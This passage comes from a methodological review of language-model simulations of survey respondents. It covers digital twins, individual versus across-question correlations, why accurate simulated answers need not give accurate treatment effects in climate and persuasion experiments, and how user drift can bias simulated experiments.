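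The correlation did rise with more information, and Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen without accuracy improving. Two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas give 3 for both, missing each by one point. Full twins might give 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but are in the right order. On average, the twins ranked people slightly better than the demographic personas did, but were no closer to people's actual answers.

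Even the correlation of 0.197 overstates how well the twins capture differences between people. An empty persona contains no information about individuals, yet its correlation was 0.080, because participants in the same study often saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version. To remove this effect from 12 of the original Twin-2K-500 experiments, Wang and colleagues subtracted each condition's average from the human and simulated answers separately, then correlated what remained. The median correlation was 0.028. In a framing experiment, the shift between conditions was similar for twins (0.94 standard deviations) and people (0.76), but the correlation within conditions was 0.003. The twins in this analysis ran on a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini.

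Peng and colleagues identify five distortions in the twins' answers:

- **Insufficient individuation.** Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also differed less from the empty persona (by 0.175 of the scale on average) than from their own human originals (0.252).
- **Stereotyping.** Twins were closer still to the personas built from demographics alone (0.132).
- **Representation bias.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance.
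- **Ideological bias.** Twins had more trust in other people than their originals did, and were more comfortable with technology, for instance with algorithms that screen job applicants.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins knew facts that their originals did not and resisted some common biases. They showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a famous published experiment but not in a newly written one, which suggests that the model had read about the first.

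The evidence for the first of these is weaker than it looks. Human answers contain noise that no twin could reproduce, so even an excellent twin's answers would differ somewhat from the person's. In Toubia and colleagues' retest, people's answers differed from their own earlier ones by 0.18 of the scale.

Low variance isn't always a fault, either. If a simulator's answers have the same mean and standard deviation σ as the human answers and correlate with them at r, its mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). At r = 0.2 this is 1.6σ², whereas giving everyone the average answer produces an error of only σ². Widening a weakly correlated simulator's answers to match the human spread can therefore make its individual predictions worse. Zhang and Ma (2026) saw a similar effect in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, where correlations on individual questions consistently fell after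 they adjusted simulated personality answers to match the human distribution. A researcher measuring how diverse opinion is needs realistic spread, but an auditor who wants Ana's baseline belief needs the best estimate for Ana, with a separate statement of how uncertain it is.

The weak result may not be due only to the language model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model, separately for each outcome, on the same 500 answers plus other participants' responses to the new question. Even with 650 of these participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen nobody's response to the new question, matched this model when it was trained on about 180 participants. Both methods therefore failed to predict much of what people answered, even from a very long questionnaire, and a better language model alone might not predict it either.

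### Correlation across questions or across persons

Park and colleagues reported correlations far higher than 0.197 in the first version of their study. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the correlations were calculated. Park and colleagues correlated each participant's simulated and real answers across questions, whereas the mega-study correlated the simulated and real answers to each question across people.

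Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the chance that the shop delivers this week, that the price falls next month, and that the machine floods the kitchen. Ana answers 90, 50 and 10 percent, and Ben answers 80, 60 and 20. A simulator swaps their answers. The correlation between simulated and real answers across the three questions is 0.98 for each person, because both consider delivery likely and a flood unlikely, but the correlation across the two people is −1 on every question. A simulator can therefore score well on correlation across questions by predicting which statements people in general agree with, and a model can learn that from the internet without any information about Ana.

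Park and colleagues' personality results fit this explanation. Simulations given only demographic information correlated with participants' Big Five traits at 0.73, although their average error was the same as if they had assigned everyone the sample mean. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation on Twin-2K-500 with several newer models. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Only the correlation across people bears on whether a simulator can distinguish customers whom a message affects from those it doesn't.

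### Has individual prediction improved?

Newer models have so far brought limited gains. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twin data, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Zhang and Ma's models scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, about the same as the original twins. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer versions within three model families on a study of how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, where party membership should be highly informative. Between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, the average error in the group-level gaps fell from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but the correlation within groups rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. For the Qwen models, the group-level error also fell, while the correlation slipped from 0.195 to 0.187.

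The main challenge to the mega-study comes from Park and colleagues' revised paper, which repeats two of its tests using Claude Opus 5.5. With only demographics in the prompt, they found the same lack of individuation. Simulations agreed with a generic persona 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the generic persona 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time. These richer simulations also reversed the stereotyping result, agreeing with the person slightly more often than with a purely demographic prediction, by 3.6 percentage points. Their standard deviation was 0.87 times the human one, compared with 0.70 for demographic prompts.

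The two studies differ in model, in source material and, most importantly, in the questions they used. Park and colleagues ran these tests on the General Social Survey, whose questions cover politics, religion and family, which people talk about in a life-story interview and on which their answers stay fairly stable. The mega-study asked about unfamiliar situations. Where Park and colleagues measured behavior, in the economic games, they found no benefit from richer data and the same hyper-rationality. Probably both studies are right about their own material, and a rich record helps predict settled attitudes but not reactions to something new. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and another co-author holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

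Other evidence on personas from 2026 is mixed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a large behavioral benchmark, Psych-201, on which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve individual predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which uses the Twin-2K-500 pricing task, specifies which survey answers should influence a prediction, in which contexts and in which direction, rather than leaving the model to sort through the whole record.

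In *Mind the Gaps*, Dahiya (2026) claims that a commercial system from the company Semilattice has the best accuracy to date. The method, a "mixture of minds", groups people who have written public texts into clusters and fine-tunes a separate model for each cluster. For merchants who take card payments, the median cluster scored 0.775, which Dahiya compares with the mega-study's 0.748. But the two scores come from different questions and populations, as Dahiya acknowledges, and accuracy depends heavily on how varied the answers are. A language model also extracted the test questions and their answers from the merchants' own writing. Each model represents a cluster, not one person, so even a perfect score would not show whether the system can tell two members of a cluster apart. Dahiya reports no correlation across people.

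### When resemblance is worth measuring

These metrics remain useful because they need only a set of human answers, which often already exists, and no new experiment. They also reveal gross failures quickly. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the digital twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number of African countries 99.95% of the time, and only 0.2% of them refused a vaccine that about 45% of people typically refuse in the same scenario. Comparing such shares with human ones is enough to rule out using that model to estimate how a misleading health message affects ordinary people.

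Accuracy for individuals matters directly when an auditor knows what Ana believed after a message and takes only her baseline belief from the simulator. Any error in the simulated baseline then becomes an equal error in the estimated effect. At the mega-study's average accuracy, that error would be about 25 points on a 100-point scale, enough to hide a 10-point effect or make one appear where none exists. If the simulator supplies both beliefs, its errors may cancel or add up, and its accuracy within each condition does not determine which.

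## Why accurate answers do not imply accurate effects

An auditor who takes both of Ana's beliefs from a simulator needs the difference between them to be right. Suppose a message about washing machines raises every customer's estimate of the breakdown risk by 3 points, moving the average from 50 to 53. Simulator A always outputs exactly what each customer believed before the message. Simulator B accounts for the message, but all its answers are 10 points too high.

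| | Mean after neutral text | Mean after message | Effect | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 53 | 3 | |
| Simulator A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Simulator B | 60 | 63 | 3 | 10 |

If half of the customers see each text, A's answers are exact for one half and 3 points off for the other, an average error of 1.5 points. A therefore has much better response fidelity than B. But B gets every individual effect right, whereas A's simulated customers never change their minds in response to a message. A regulator who relied on A would clear every shop.

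### Which errors cancel

Write the simulator's answer for person i in condition a as Y_i(a) + e_i(a), the true potential outcome plus an error. The error in the simulated effect on that person is then

e_i(1) − e_i(0).

An effect is estimated as the difference between two conditions, so an error that is the same in both cancels out, such as a consistent overestimate of how much people worry about machines breaking. An error that appears in only one condition remains in full in the estimated effect, as when the model reacts more strongly to a ten-minute deadline than people do. User drift, in which the message changes the simulated person's unstated traits, also produces errors that differ between conditions.

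Even small departures from perfect cancellation matter for individual effects. If a simulator's errors average zero with standard deviation σ in each condition and correlate at ρ between conditions, the errors in its individual effects have standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 20 points, that is 28 points if the errors are uncorrelated, 9 points if ρ = 0.9, and 2.8 points if ρ = 0.99, which is still almost as large as the effect of the message. Response metrics measure σ but can't estimate ρ, because nobody observes the same person's answer in both conditions.

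Sufficiently accurate answers do guarantee accurate average effects. With groups of equal size, the error in the average effect can't exceed twice the overall mean absolute error, and simulator A reaches that limit (2 × 1.5 = 3). A simulator with a mean absolute error of half a point would be within 1 point of the true average effect. At a mean absolute error of 24 points, which is typical of the study described below, the limit is 48 points, too large for the guarantee to be useful.

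Response metrics are also bad at detecting a missed effect. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, so its mean squared error is 400. If it misses the 3-point effect completely but keeps the overall average right, it is 1.5 points too high in one condition and 1.5 points too low in the other. Its mean squared error rises by 2.25, or about 0.6%, which a researcher comparing two prompts would hardly notice.

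### Eleven climate messages in 62 countries

Li and Ji tested whether accurate answers come with accurate effects in practice. Their human data came from the randomized experiment that Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the dataset, 258 researchers took part and collected the answers between July 2022 and July 2023. Li and Ji used data from 59,508 participants in 62 countries, each of whom had received one of 11 interventions or none. In one intervention, participants were told that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming. In another, they were told that more and more people were taking action, and in a third, they were asked to write a letter from their future selves.

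The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. The action measure let participants get up to eight trees planted by working through an online task. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

Li and Ji then simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt described the person's age, gender, country, education, household possessions, social status, political orientation and estimate of the scientific consensus. If the person had received an intervention, the prompt included its text. The simulated effect in a country was the difference in mean simulated answers between people who had received the intervention and people who had not. Li and Ji compared these results with those of conventional linear regression and LASSO, which shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero.

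| Model | Response error | Effect error | Effect error: belief | Effect error: policy | Effect error: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 23.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| LASSO | 23.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.3 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |

Compared with the regressions, the language models had an average response error only 1.07 times as large but an average effect error 2.10 times as large. Of the three language models, Claude 3 Haiku had the largest response error for action but the smallest effect error.

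Accurate answers in a country also did not indicate accurate effects there. The rank correlation between errors in answers and errors in effects was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, two countries were in the top ten for accuracy of both answers and effects, and chance alone would produce between one and two. In some comparisons, the group with less accurate answers had more accurate effects. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's answers were 1.8 points less accurate in countries with high internet use than in countries with low use, but its effects were 2.4 points more accurate. However, both its answers and its effects were less accurate for right-leaning participants.

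### Choosing a prompt by its answers

Researchers usually improve a simulator by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose answers best match real ones. Li and Ji tested prompts on 5,093 people from the control group, who had seen no intervention. One prompt added the real answers of six similar people. Another had the model infer the person's values, beliefs about climate and sense of obligation before answering. The prompt with examples reduced the response error on the control group from 23.8 to 22.9 points, while the prompt about values left it at 23.8.

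Choosing prompts by their fit to control-group answers raised the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku's error for action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This happened even though the example answers came from people in the same country and experimental condition, so the model had seen how real participants responded to the intervention. The values-first prompt, which fit the control-group answers no better than the original prompt, reduced each model's average effect error by 34% to 41%.

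Li and Ji also estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in both kinds of error. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in response error, but the prompt and its interaction with the outcome explained 24% to 65% of the variation in effect error, depending on the model. Checking only the answers would therefore make the choice of prompt seem unimportant.

They repeated the analysis on two more climate experiments. One, run in 12 countries, tested six messages designed to prepare people for climate disinformation. The other, run in 27 countries, tested two messages about the scientific consensus.

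| Experiment | Prompt | Response error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Profile only | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| Disinformation | With examples | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Disinformation | Values first | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| Consensus | Profile only | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | With examples | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | Values first | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the least accurate answers gave the most accurate effects. But in the disinformation experiment, adding examples reduced the errors in both answers and effects by about a quarter. In the consensus experiment, the prompts differed too little for their ranking to be meaningful. The language models in that experiment were also about as accurate as the regressions, so the factor of 2.10 found in the main dataset does not apply to language models in general.

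### Did the regressions have an unfair advantage?

The regressions were fitted to outcomes from people who received the interventions, but the language models with the basic prompt were not given those outcomes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that language models do worse than a method with the same information. Li and Ji's methods section describes a separate regression for each condition, which would amount to estimating each effect from part of the experiment itself, but a supplementary table describes demographic models fitted to all 12 conditions together. If those models contained no variable for the condition, they predicted nearly the same answers whatever the person had read, like simulator A. Their low effect error would then mean mainly that the human effects were small, and the comparison would suggest that the language model simulations did worse than a prediction of no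 effect.

Sampling error in the human data also inflates the measured effect errors. If the 59,508 participants were spread evenly, each condition in each country would have about 80. If belief scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which fits the regressions' mean error of 15, the standard error of the human effect estimated in one country is about 3.2 points. Even a perfect simulator would appear to be off by about 2.5 points on average. The regressions' error of 3.0 for belief is close to this, and the language models' errors of 6.5 to 12.5 are well above it. The same noise weakens any correlation between response error and effect error, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.10.

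All three language models were lightweight versions, several generations behind those of late 2026, and Li and Ji did not fine-tune them. All three experiments concerned climate change. The study shows that the two kinds of accuracy can differ widely, but its numbers may not apply to a current model or to one trained on human behaviour.

### A newer model and the prediction of zero

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, again on climate messages. In one of the two experiments they reconstructed, some of the 4,003 American participants were told that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming, and the rest were not. The researchers gave the model the answers each person had given before that point and had it respond both with and without the statistic.

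Shao and colleagues counted a simulated effect as equivalent to the human one if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 0.10 standard deviations of zero. For people's intention to speak publicly about the climate, the simulated effect was 0.028 standard deviations and the human effect was 0.007, so the simulation passed. Simulator A would also have passed, because the human effect was so close to zero that a prediction of no effect was bound to pass. Shao and colleagues could have calculated this before running the model.

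The message shifted what participants thought other Americans believed by 0.351 standard deviations, but the simulation produced a shift of only 0.065. The simulation more closely matched how the effect varied between people. Those who had underestimated public support more moved further, with a slope of −0.162 in the simulation and −0.182 in the human data. Shao and colleagues picked out the result on average beliefs after inspecting the data, so it needs to be replicated, but all five models that answered these questions underestimated the human effect. In Li and Ji's main experiment, GPT-4o-mini overestimated effects on belief for all three types of intervention. Because the errors go in both directions, researchers can't correct simulated effects by shrinking them all by a fixed factor.

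Shao and colleagues also applied the check to an older success, the GPT-4 predictions that Ashokkumar and Hewitt's team had made for 70 survey experiments. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons, but a prediction of zero would also have passed on 42 of them. Zero failed on the other 16, and a simulator that did not respond to the treatments would be expected to pass fewer than two such comparisons. GPT-4 was therefore responding to the messages, but most of its passes do not show this.

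### Editing a message's persuasive force

A researcher can test for a simulator like A without new human data by editing the message and checking whether the answers change. Li and Ji used GPT-5.4 to write three new versions of three interventions, checked the edits themselves, and ran each version through GPT-4o-mini. The original consensus message attributes climate change mainly to human activity.

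| Version | What the edited consensus message gives as the cause |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Human actions, in different words |
| Force removed | Still under study |
| Force reversed | Natural cycles |

Removing the persuasive force from the consensus message reduced the effect error by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support. The reductions were about half as large for the message about changing social norms and smaller still for the letter from the future self. Since GPT-4o-mini had overestimated these effects, the reductions indicate that it predicted smaller effects for weaker texts, so its predictions evidently depended on the arguments. For action, the changes followed no coherent pattern.

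Nobody showed the edited texts to people, so Li and Ji compared the simulated effect of a weakened message with the human effect of the original. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that the simulation improved. The probe can rule out a simulator that doesn't respond to persuasive content, but it can't establish that a simulator responds by the right amount.

The size of the error also depended on how an intervention works. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effect on belief by about 10 points for imagination exercises, such as the letter from the future self, by 8 points for interventions that presented reasons or evidence, and by 3 points for appeals to norms and group identity. Li and Ji suggest that an argument's effect comes mostly from its text, whereas an exercise works through an experience that differs between people and is barely captured in writing. Another, simpler cause may be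 that the participants wrote the letter, while the model received the instructions and had to return only numbers.

### Beliefs that turn into actions too easily

People who believed more strongly in climate change did only slightly more work to get trees planted (a correlation of 0.11). In the GPT-4o-mini simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with examples and 0.75 with the values-first prompt, even though Li and Ji asked about each outcome in a separate run. The link between the interventions' effects was also too strong in the simulations. In the human data, an intervention's effect on belief was almost unrelated to its effect on action (a correlation of −0.03), compared with a correlation of 0.82 in the values-first simulations.

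Noise could explain some of the difference, since a single tree-planting task measures a person's habits imperfectly and the model ran without randomness, but it can't plausibly explain all of it. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.39 to an observed 0.11, the reliabilities of the belief and action measures would have to multiply to about 0.08. If the belief questionnaire were reliable, the task results would have to be almost entirely due to chance.

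Li and Ji attribute the excess consistency to the text models learn from. People who write about what they did usually give reasons that fit, and seldom mention the times they agreed with a cause and did nothing. The values-first prompt adds to the consistency by asking the model to reason from values to behaviour. It gave the most accurate effects for belief and policy but also made the simulated people the most consistent, and it did little to improve accuracy for action. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites other cases, including simulated philosophers whose opinions correlated too strongly across questions.

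Li and Ji told the model that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than views do, but this did not solve the problem. The error for action fell from 1.36 to 1.20 points for the consensus message and hardly changed for the norms message. For the letter from the future self, it rose from 0.24 to 0.88 points because the model overcorrected.

This distortion could mislead an auditor in both directions. A news article might convince Ana that machines break often without leading her to buy a warranty, but a simulator that ties action to belief would predict that she buys one. The ten-minute deadline might make her buy without changing what she thinks about breakdowns. The same simulator would show no change in belief and could predict that the message had no effect, in the kind of case where a charge of manipulation is most plausible.

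### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

A discount might persuade a customer who declined a warranty because of its price, but confirm the suspicions of one who declined because she distrusts the shop. Two simulators that both predict a customer's refusal could therefore disagree about how she would respond to a discount if they attribute the refusal to different reasons. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) proposes auditing the reasons as well as the answer.

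Pandey and Jajoo showed descriptions of three sunscreens to 94 women in India, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each one and explained why. A language model coded each explanation into seven types of reason, such as price or trust in the evidence. Each type was scored +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it weighed against buying and 0 if it was absent. Pandey and Jajoo then trained a regression to predict each rating from the woman's characteristics and the product, with and without her reasons. Including the reasons reduced the mean error from 0.86 to 0.63 points.

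They then had a language model predict the reasons from the woman's characteristics and the product description, and put the predicted reasons into the same regression. The results for 30 difficult cases were as follows.

| Reasons supplied to the regression | Mean error in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Another woman's, at random | 1.85 |
| Predicted by the language model | 2.28 |

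The model's predicted reasons were worse than none. Only 21% of them matched a reason the woman had given. Pandey and Jajoo found that the model tended to repeat the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulation could count the natural ingredients in the product's favour because the description presented them as a benefit.

This mistake is worrying for persuasion research, since a simulator that adopts a message's claims will tend to respond as if the message were convincing. The evidence is thin, though, because the sample was small and covered one type of product, the 30 cases were chosen for difficulty, and both researchers work for a company, Kairosity. The women also explained their ratings after giving them, so some of the reasons may be later justifications. Pandey and Jajoo accept that the method identifies no causal effects.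 Testing whether price held a woman back would require varying the price.

### Will better response models bring better effects?

There is a good argument that the gap will close by itself as simulators improve. A simulator that predicted everyone's answer correctly in both conditions would get every effect right, and simulator A fails because its answers after the message are wrong. Training could move simulators toward this accuracy. When the data come from a randomized experiment, the predictions with the smallest mean squared error are the average answers of similar people in each condition, and the differences between these averages are the correct subgroup effects. On this view, Li and Ji's results describe weak models that are not yet accurate enough.

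The best evidence for it so far is Chiron, the model that Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) present in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They fine-tuned an open model on questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. Chiron predicted individuals' withheld answers with an accuracy of 0.504 across 29 domains, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also predicted effects much more accurately, with a mean error of 0.22 standard deviations on 25 effects from eight experiments held out of its training, compared with 1.25 or more for the general-purpose models.

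However, better prediction of individuals may not be why Chiron's simulated effects became more accurate. Ye and colleagues also trained the model on artificial respondents whose answers reproduced the published means, spreads and treatment effects of 63 other experiments. The main comparison can't separate the benefit of this direct training on effects from the benefit of what the model learned about individuals.

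The choice of scale probably contributed too. Ye and colleagues measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation within them. If a message moves people by 3 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.15. If a simulator predicts the same 3 points but its simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 4, d is 0.75. Chiron's training restored realistic variation, which would reduce the error in d even if its predicted shifts in points were no better than before. Chiron's remaining error is slightly larger than 0.2, the conventional value for a small effect.

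Training on answers alone could teach a simulator accurate effects, but only slowly, because missing a small effect adds so little to the response error. A model trained only on ordinary surveys has even less information about effects, since its training data never include the same question asked after different messages. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which fine-tunes a simulator on a small pilot survey, warns that closely recovering the statistical structure of the answers does not make the simulator suitable for causal inference.

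A convincing test would compare a series of models that differ in response accuracy, measured only on people who saw no message. Each model would predict the effects in the same new experiments, whose results were unpublished when its training ended. The researchers would score the predicted effects in the original units and compare them with a baseline that always predicts zero. If the optimistic view is right, the models with the most accurate control-group answers should also have the smallest effect errors, and they should beat the baseline on messages that had a clear effect. Retraining Chiron without the artificial respondents would show how much the individual data contribute alone. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) recommends validating a simulator on the exact quantity it will be used to estimate. For an auditor, that quantity is the effect, regardless of the trend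 across models.

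## When the treatment changes who is being simulated

Li and Ji found that a simulator can give accurate answers but inaccurate estimates of a treatment's effects. One possible cause is that the runs with and without the treatment simulate different people. A description of Ana leaves out most of what is true of her, and the language model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the message whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say this is how user drift arises.

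### How two copies of one persona come apart

Their example is a test of two chatbot health coaches on a simulated user, a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep each conversation coherent, the model may answer the technical coach as a serious athlete and the other coach as someone who seldom exercises. Participants in a human experiment with random assignment already have their exercise habits when they meet a coach, whereas the simulated user's habits take shape after the coach has spoken.

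Let X stand for all of a user's attributes and L for those in the prompt. The researcher wants to know how users who fit the description would rate coach a on average:

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | L) dX.

The integral takes the mean rating that each kind of user would give coach a, and weights it by the share of that kind among everyone who fits the description. These shares are the same for both coaches. The simulator instead produces

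E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX.

Only the weights differ. P(X | A = a, L) is the share of each kind of user among those who fit the description L and have coach a. These are the shares in the records of a gym where members pick their own coach and athletes prefer the technical one. Language models learn largely from text about people who chose their circumstances this way, which is why Lin and colleagues compare a simulated experiment to an observational study.

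Suppose athletes rate every coach 8 out of 10 and inactive users rate every coach 4, so the choice of coach does not affect anyone's rating.

| | Technical coach | Plain coach |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users who are athletes | 80% | 30% |
| Mean rating | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 |

The simulated effect is 2.0 points, all of it due to the change in users. Lin and colleagues prove that the simulated effect equals the true average effect plus this selection bias, which can be positive or negative. If the simulator had produced athletes for the plain coach and inactive users for the technical coach, in the same proportions, the bias would have been −2.0 and would have cancelled out a real benefit of 2 points.

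### A more gullible Ana

Suppose Ana is a careful shopper who has a 20% chance of buying the warranty whichever text she sees. An impulsive shopper with the same recorded characteristics has a 70% chance with either text. If the model simulates Ana as impulsive in 80% of runs with the ten-minute message and in 10% of runs with the neutral description, the simulated chances of a purchase are 60% and 25%. The difference of 0.35 is over the regulator's threshold of 0.3, so the regulator would find that the shop manipulated Ana, even though the message did not change her decision.

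The opposite mistake is just as possible. Shops often pressure customers who hesitate, and a model that had learned this pattern would make Ana more reluctant when the ten-minute message appears. Researchers might then conclude that the message had no influence on her when it did make her buy.

Drift is a change in facts that were settled before Ana saw the message, such as her past purchases or how easily she gives in to pressure. She might infer from the deadline that stock is running low, but that inference is part of how the message affects a real person, so the simulator should reproduce it.

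Human survey experiments have a related problem. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that calling a hypothetical country "a democracy" also changes where participants think it is, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of democracy. But the participants remain the same people, whereas in a simulation the treatment can change the person as well as the scenario.

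### Prices that change the past

The earliest evidence in this line of work came from simulated grocery shopping. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini play a customer looking at one of 40 products, at one of 11 prices between zero and twice the regular price, and asked it to fill in details that the prompt left blank. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase of the product, a higher price for the competing brand, and a longer time until the product expired.

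A randomly chosen price today cannot change what a customer paid last month, so the shift in the past price is clearly drift. The other two shifts are less clearly drift, because a person who sees expensive cola might reasonably conclude that she is in an expensive shop.

Gui and Toubia then compared simulated purchases with the answers of about 1,000 Americans. The human participants bought less as prices rose. Simulated purchases rose with price at first and fell only at higher prices, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. A shop that relied on the simulation would raise some prices to sell more. Drift is a plausible cause, but the main experiment doesn't prove it, because the researchers asked about purchases and past prices in separate prompts.

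### Asking about traits that the message cannot change

After the message, a researcher can ask about some of a simulated user's unstated traits, though not all. Epidemiologists call such a question a negative control outcome. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid one. The treatment must have no causal effect on it, and it must share the sources of bias that affect the main outcome. For Ana, the researcher could ask how many extended warranties she bought last year. The ten-minute message can't change that number, but an impulsive Ana would probably report a higher one.

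Lin and colleagues measure drift as the total variation distance between the answers to a control question in the two conditions. In the coaching example, the control question could be whether the user ran a race last year. If every athlete and no inactive user did, 80% of users say yes in one condition and 30% in the other, so the distance is 0.5.

They applied this check in three settings. In the survey setting, the model received a person's age and sex, along with a statement that either called border security a top concern or suggested that enforcement should be a lower priority. It then rated how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other two, it exchanged messages with a recommender chatbot biased for or against a particular book or film, then rated how likely it was to read the book or watch the film. The control questions covered citizenship, race, party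 and ideology, along with five other policy priorities in the survey and whether the user had already heard of the book or film in the chatbot settings. Each question went to a separate copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another.

Most of the six models drifted substantially. In the survey, the models drifted by similar amounts, except for the small Gemma-3-4B, which drifted far more. With the recommenders, drift varied widely, and GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B hardly drifted at all when discussing films. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the context. In support, they found that the two models that hardly drifted were also the worst at repeating their own persona after a conversation about books. But Gemma-3-4B's large drift in the survey doesn't fit this explanation.

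Some of the measured distance between the two sets of answers is due to chance, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. For a yes/no trait on which a persona's answers split evenly, 30 runs per condition (the usual number in the study) would give an average distance of about 0.10 without any drift. Five runs, the number for Gemini 3 Flash, would give about 0.25. Some of the survey's control questions may also fail the first condition. For example, a statement about national security could change how much priority a real person gives to terrorism, in which case part of the distance would be a genuine effect.

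The users can differ between conditions even when the distance is small. Suppose 55% of athletes and 50% of inactive users own a dog. A researcher who used dog ownership as the control in the coaching example would find a distance of 0.025, which is hard to distinguish from noise, even though the false effect is 2 points. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) makes the general point that a small bias in the control can accompany a large bias in the outcome of interest. Bots and colleagues add that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the control. Lin and colleagues saw this weakness in the book setting. Some models' demographic answers barely differed between conditions, but the estimated effect was still changing as the researchers added detail to the personas.

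Researchers should therefore explain why a control would pick up the drift that worries them. This is rare even in epidemiology. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, and only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the bias of the main outcome.

### Fixing the traits in both conditions

If drift occurs in traits that the prompt leaves open, the obvious remedy is to specify them. Lin and colleagues do this in rounds:

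1. Run every persona under both conditions, and record the answers to the main question and the control questions.
2. Compute the distance for each persona and take the average.
3. If the average is above a chosen threshold, ask the simulated users about further traits after each condition.
4. For each persona, pick one of these sets of answers at random from all the runs, and add it to the description used in both conditions.
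5. Repeat until the distance is below the threshold or the budget runs out.

In the coaching example, a random pick makes the user an athlete 55% of the time, the average of 80% and 30%. If the model follows the new description, the user is an athlete with both coaches or with neither, so the mean rating is 6.2 for each coach and the false effect disappears.

The experiments added traits two at a time, starting with region, income, education, marital status and religion. They then added 20 questions written for the setting, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants or reads reviews before choosing a book.

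In the survey, drift was lower at the end of the procedure than at the start. For several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-30B, it first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. It began to fall when they added the questions about religion, and fell further with the targeted questions. The early increase is a concern in practice because many personas contain little more than such demographic facts.

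With the recommenders, the results depended on the model:

- Gemma-4-31B drifted clearly less after adjustment for both books and films.
- Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B improved clearly for books.
- Both versions of Qwen3-30B improved clearly for films.
- GPT-OSS-20B changed little or not at all.

The estimated effects changed during the first rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that drift had biased the early estimates, since extra detail should hardly matter if the two groups of users are already alike. But they had no human results for the same statements and conversations, so they could not check whether the effects settled on the right values. A model could simulate the same athlete with both coaches and still exaggerate how much he likes technical language. The simulator in the previous section whose customers never changed their minds would also show no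 drift.

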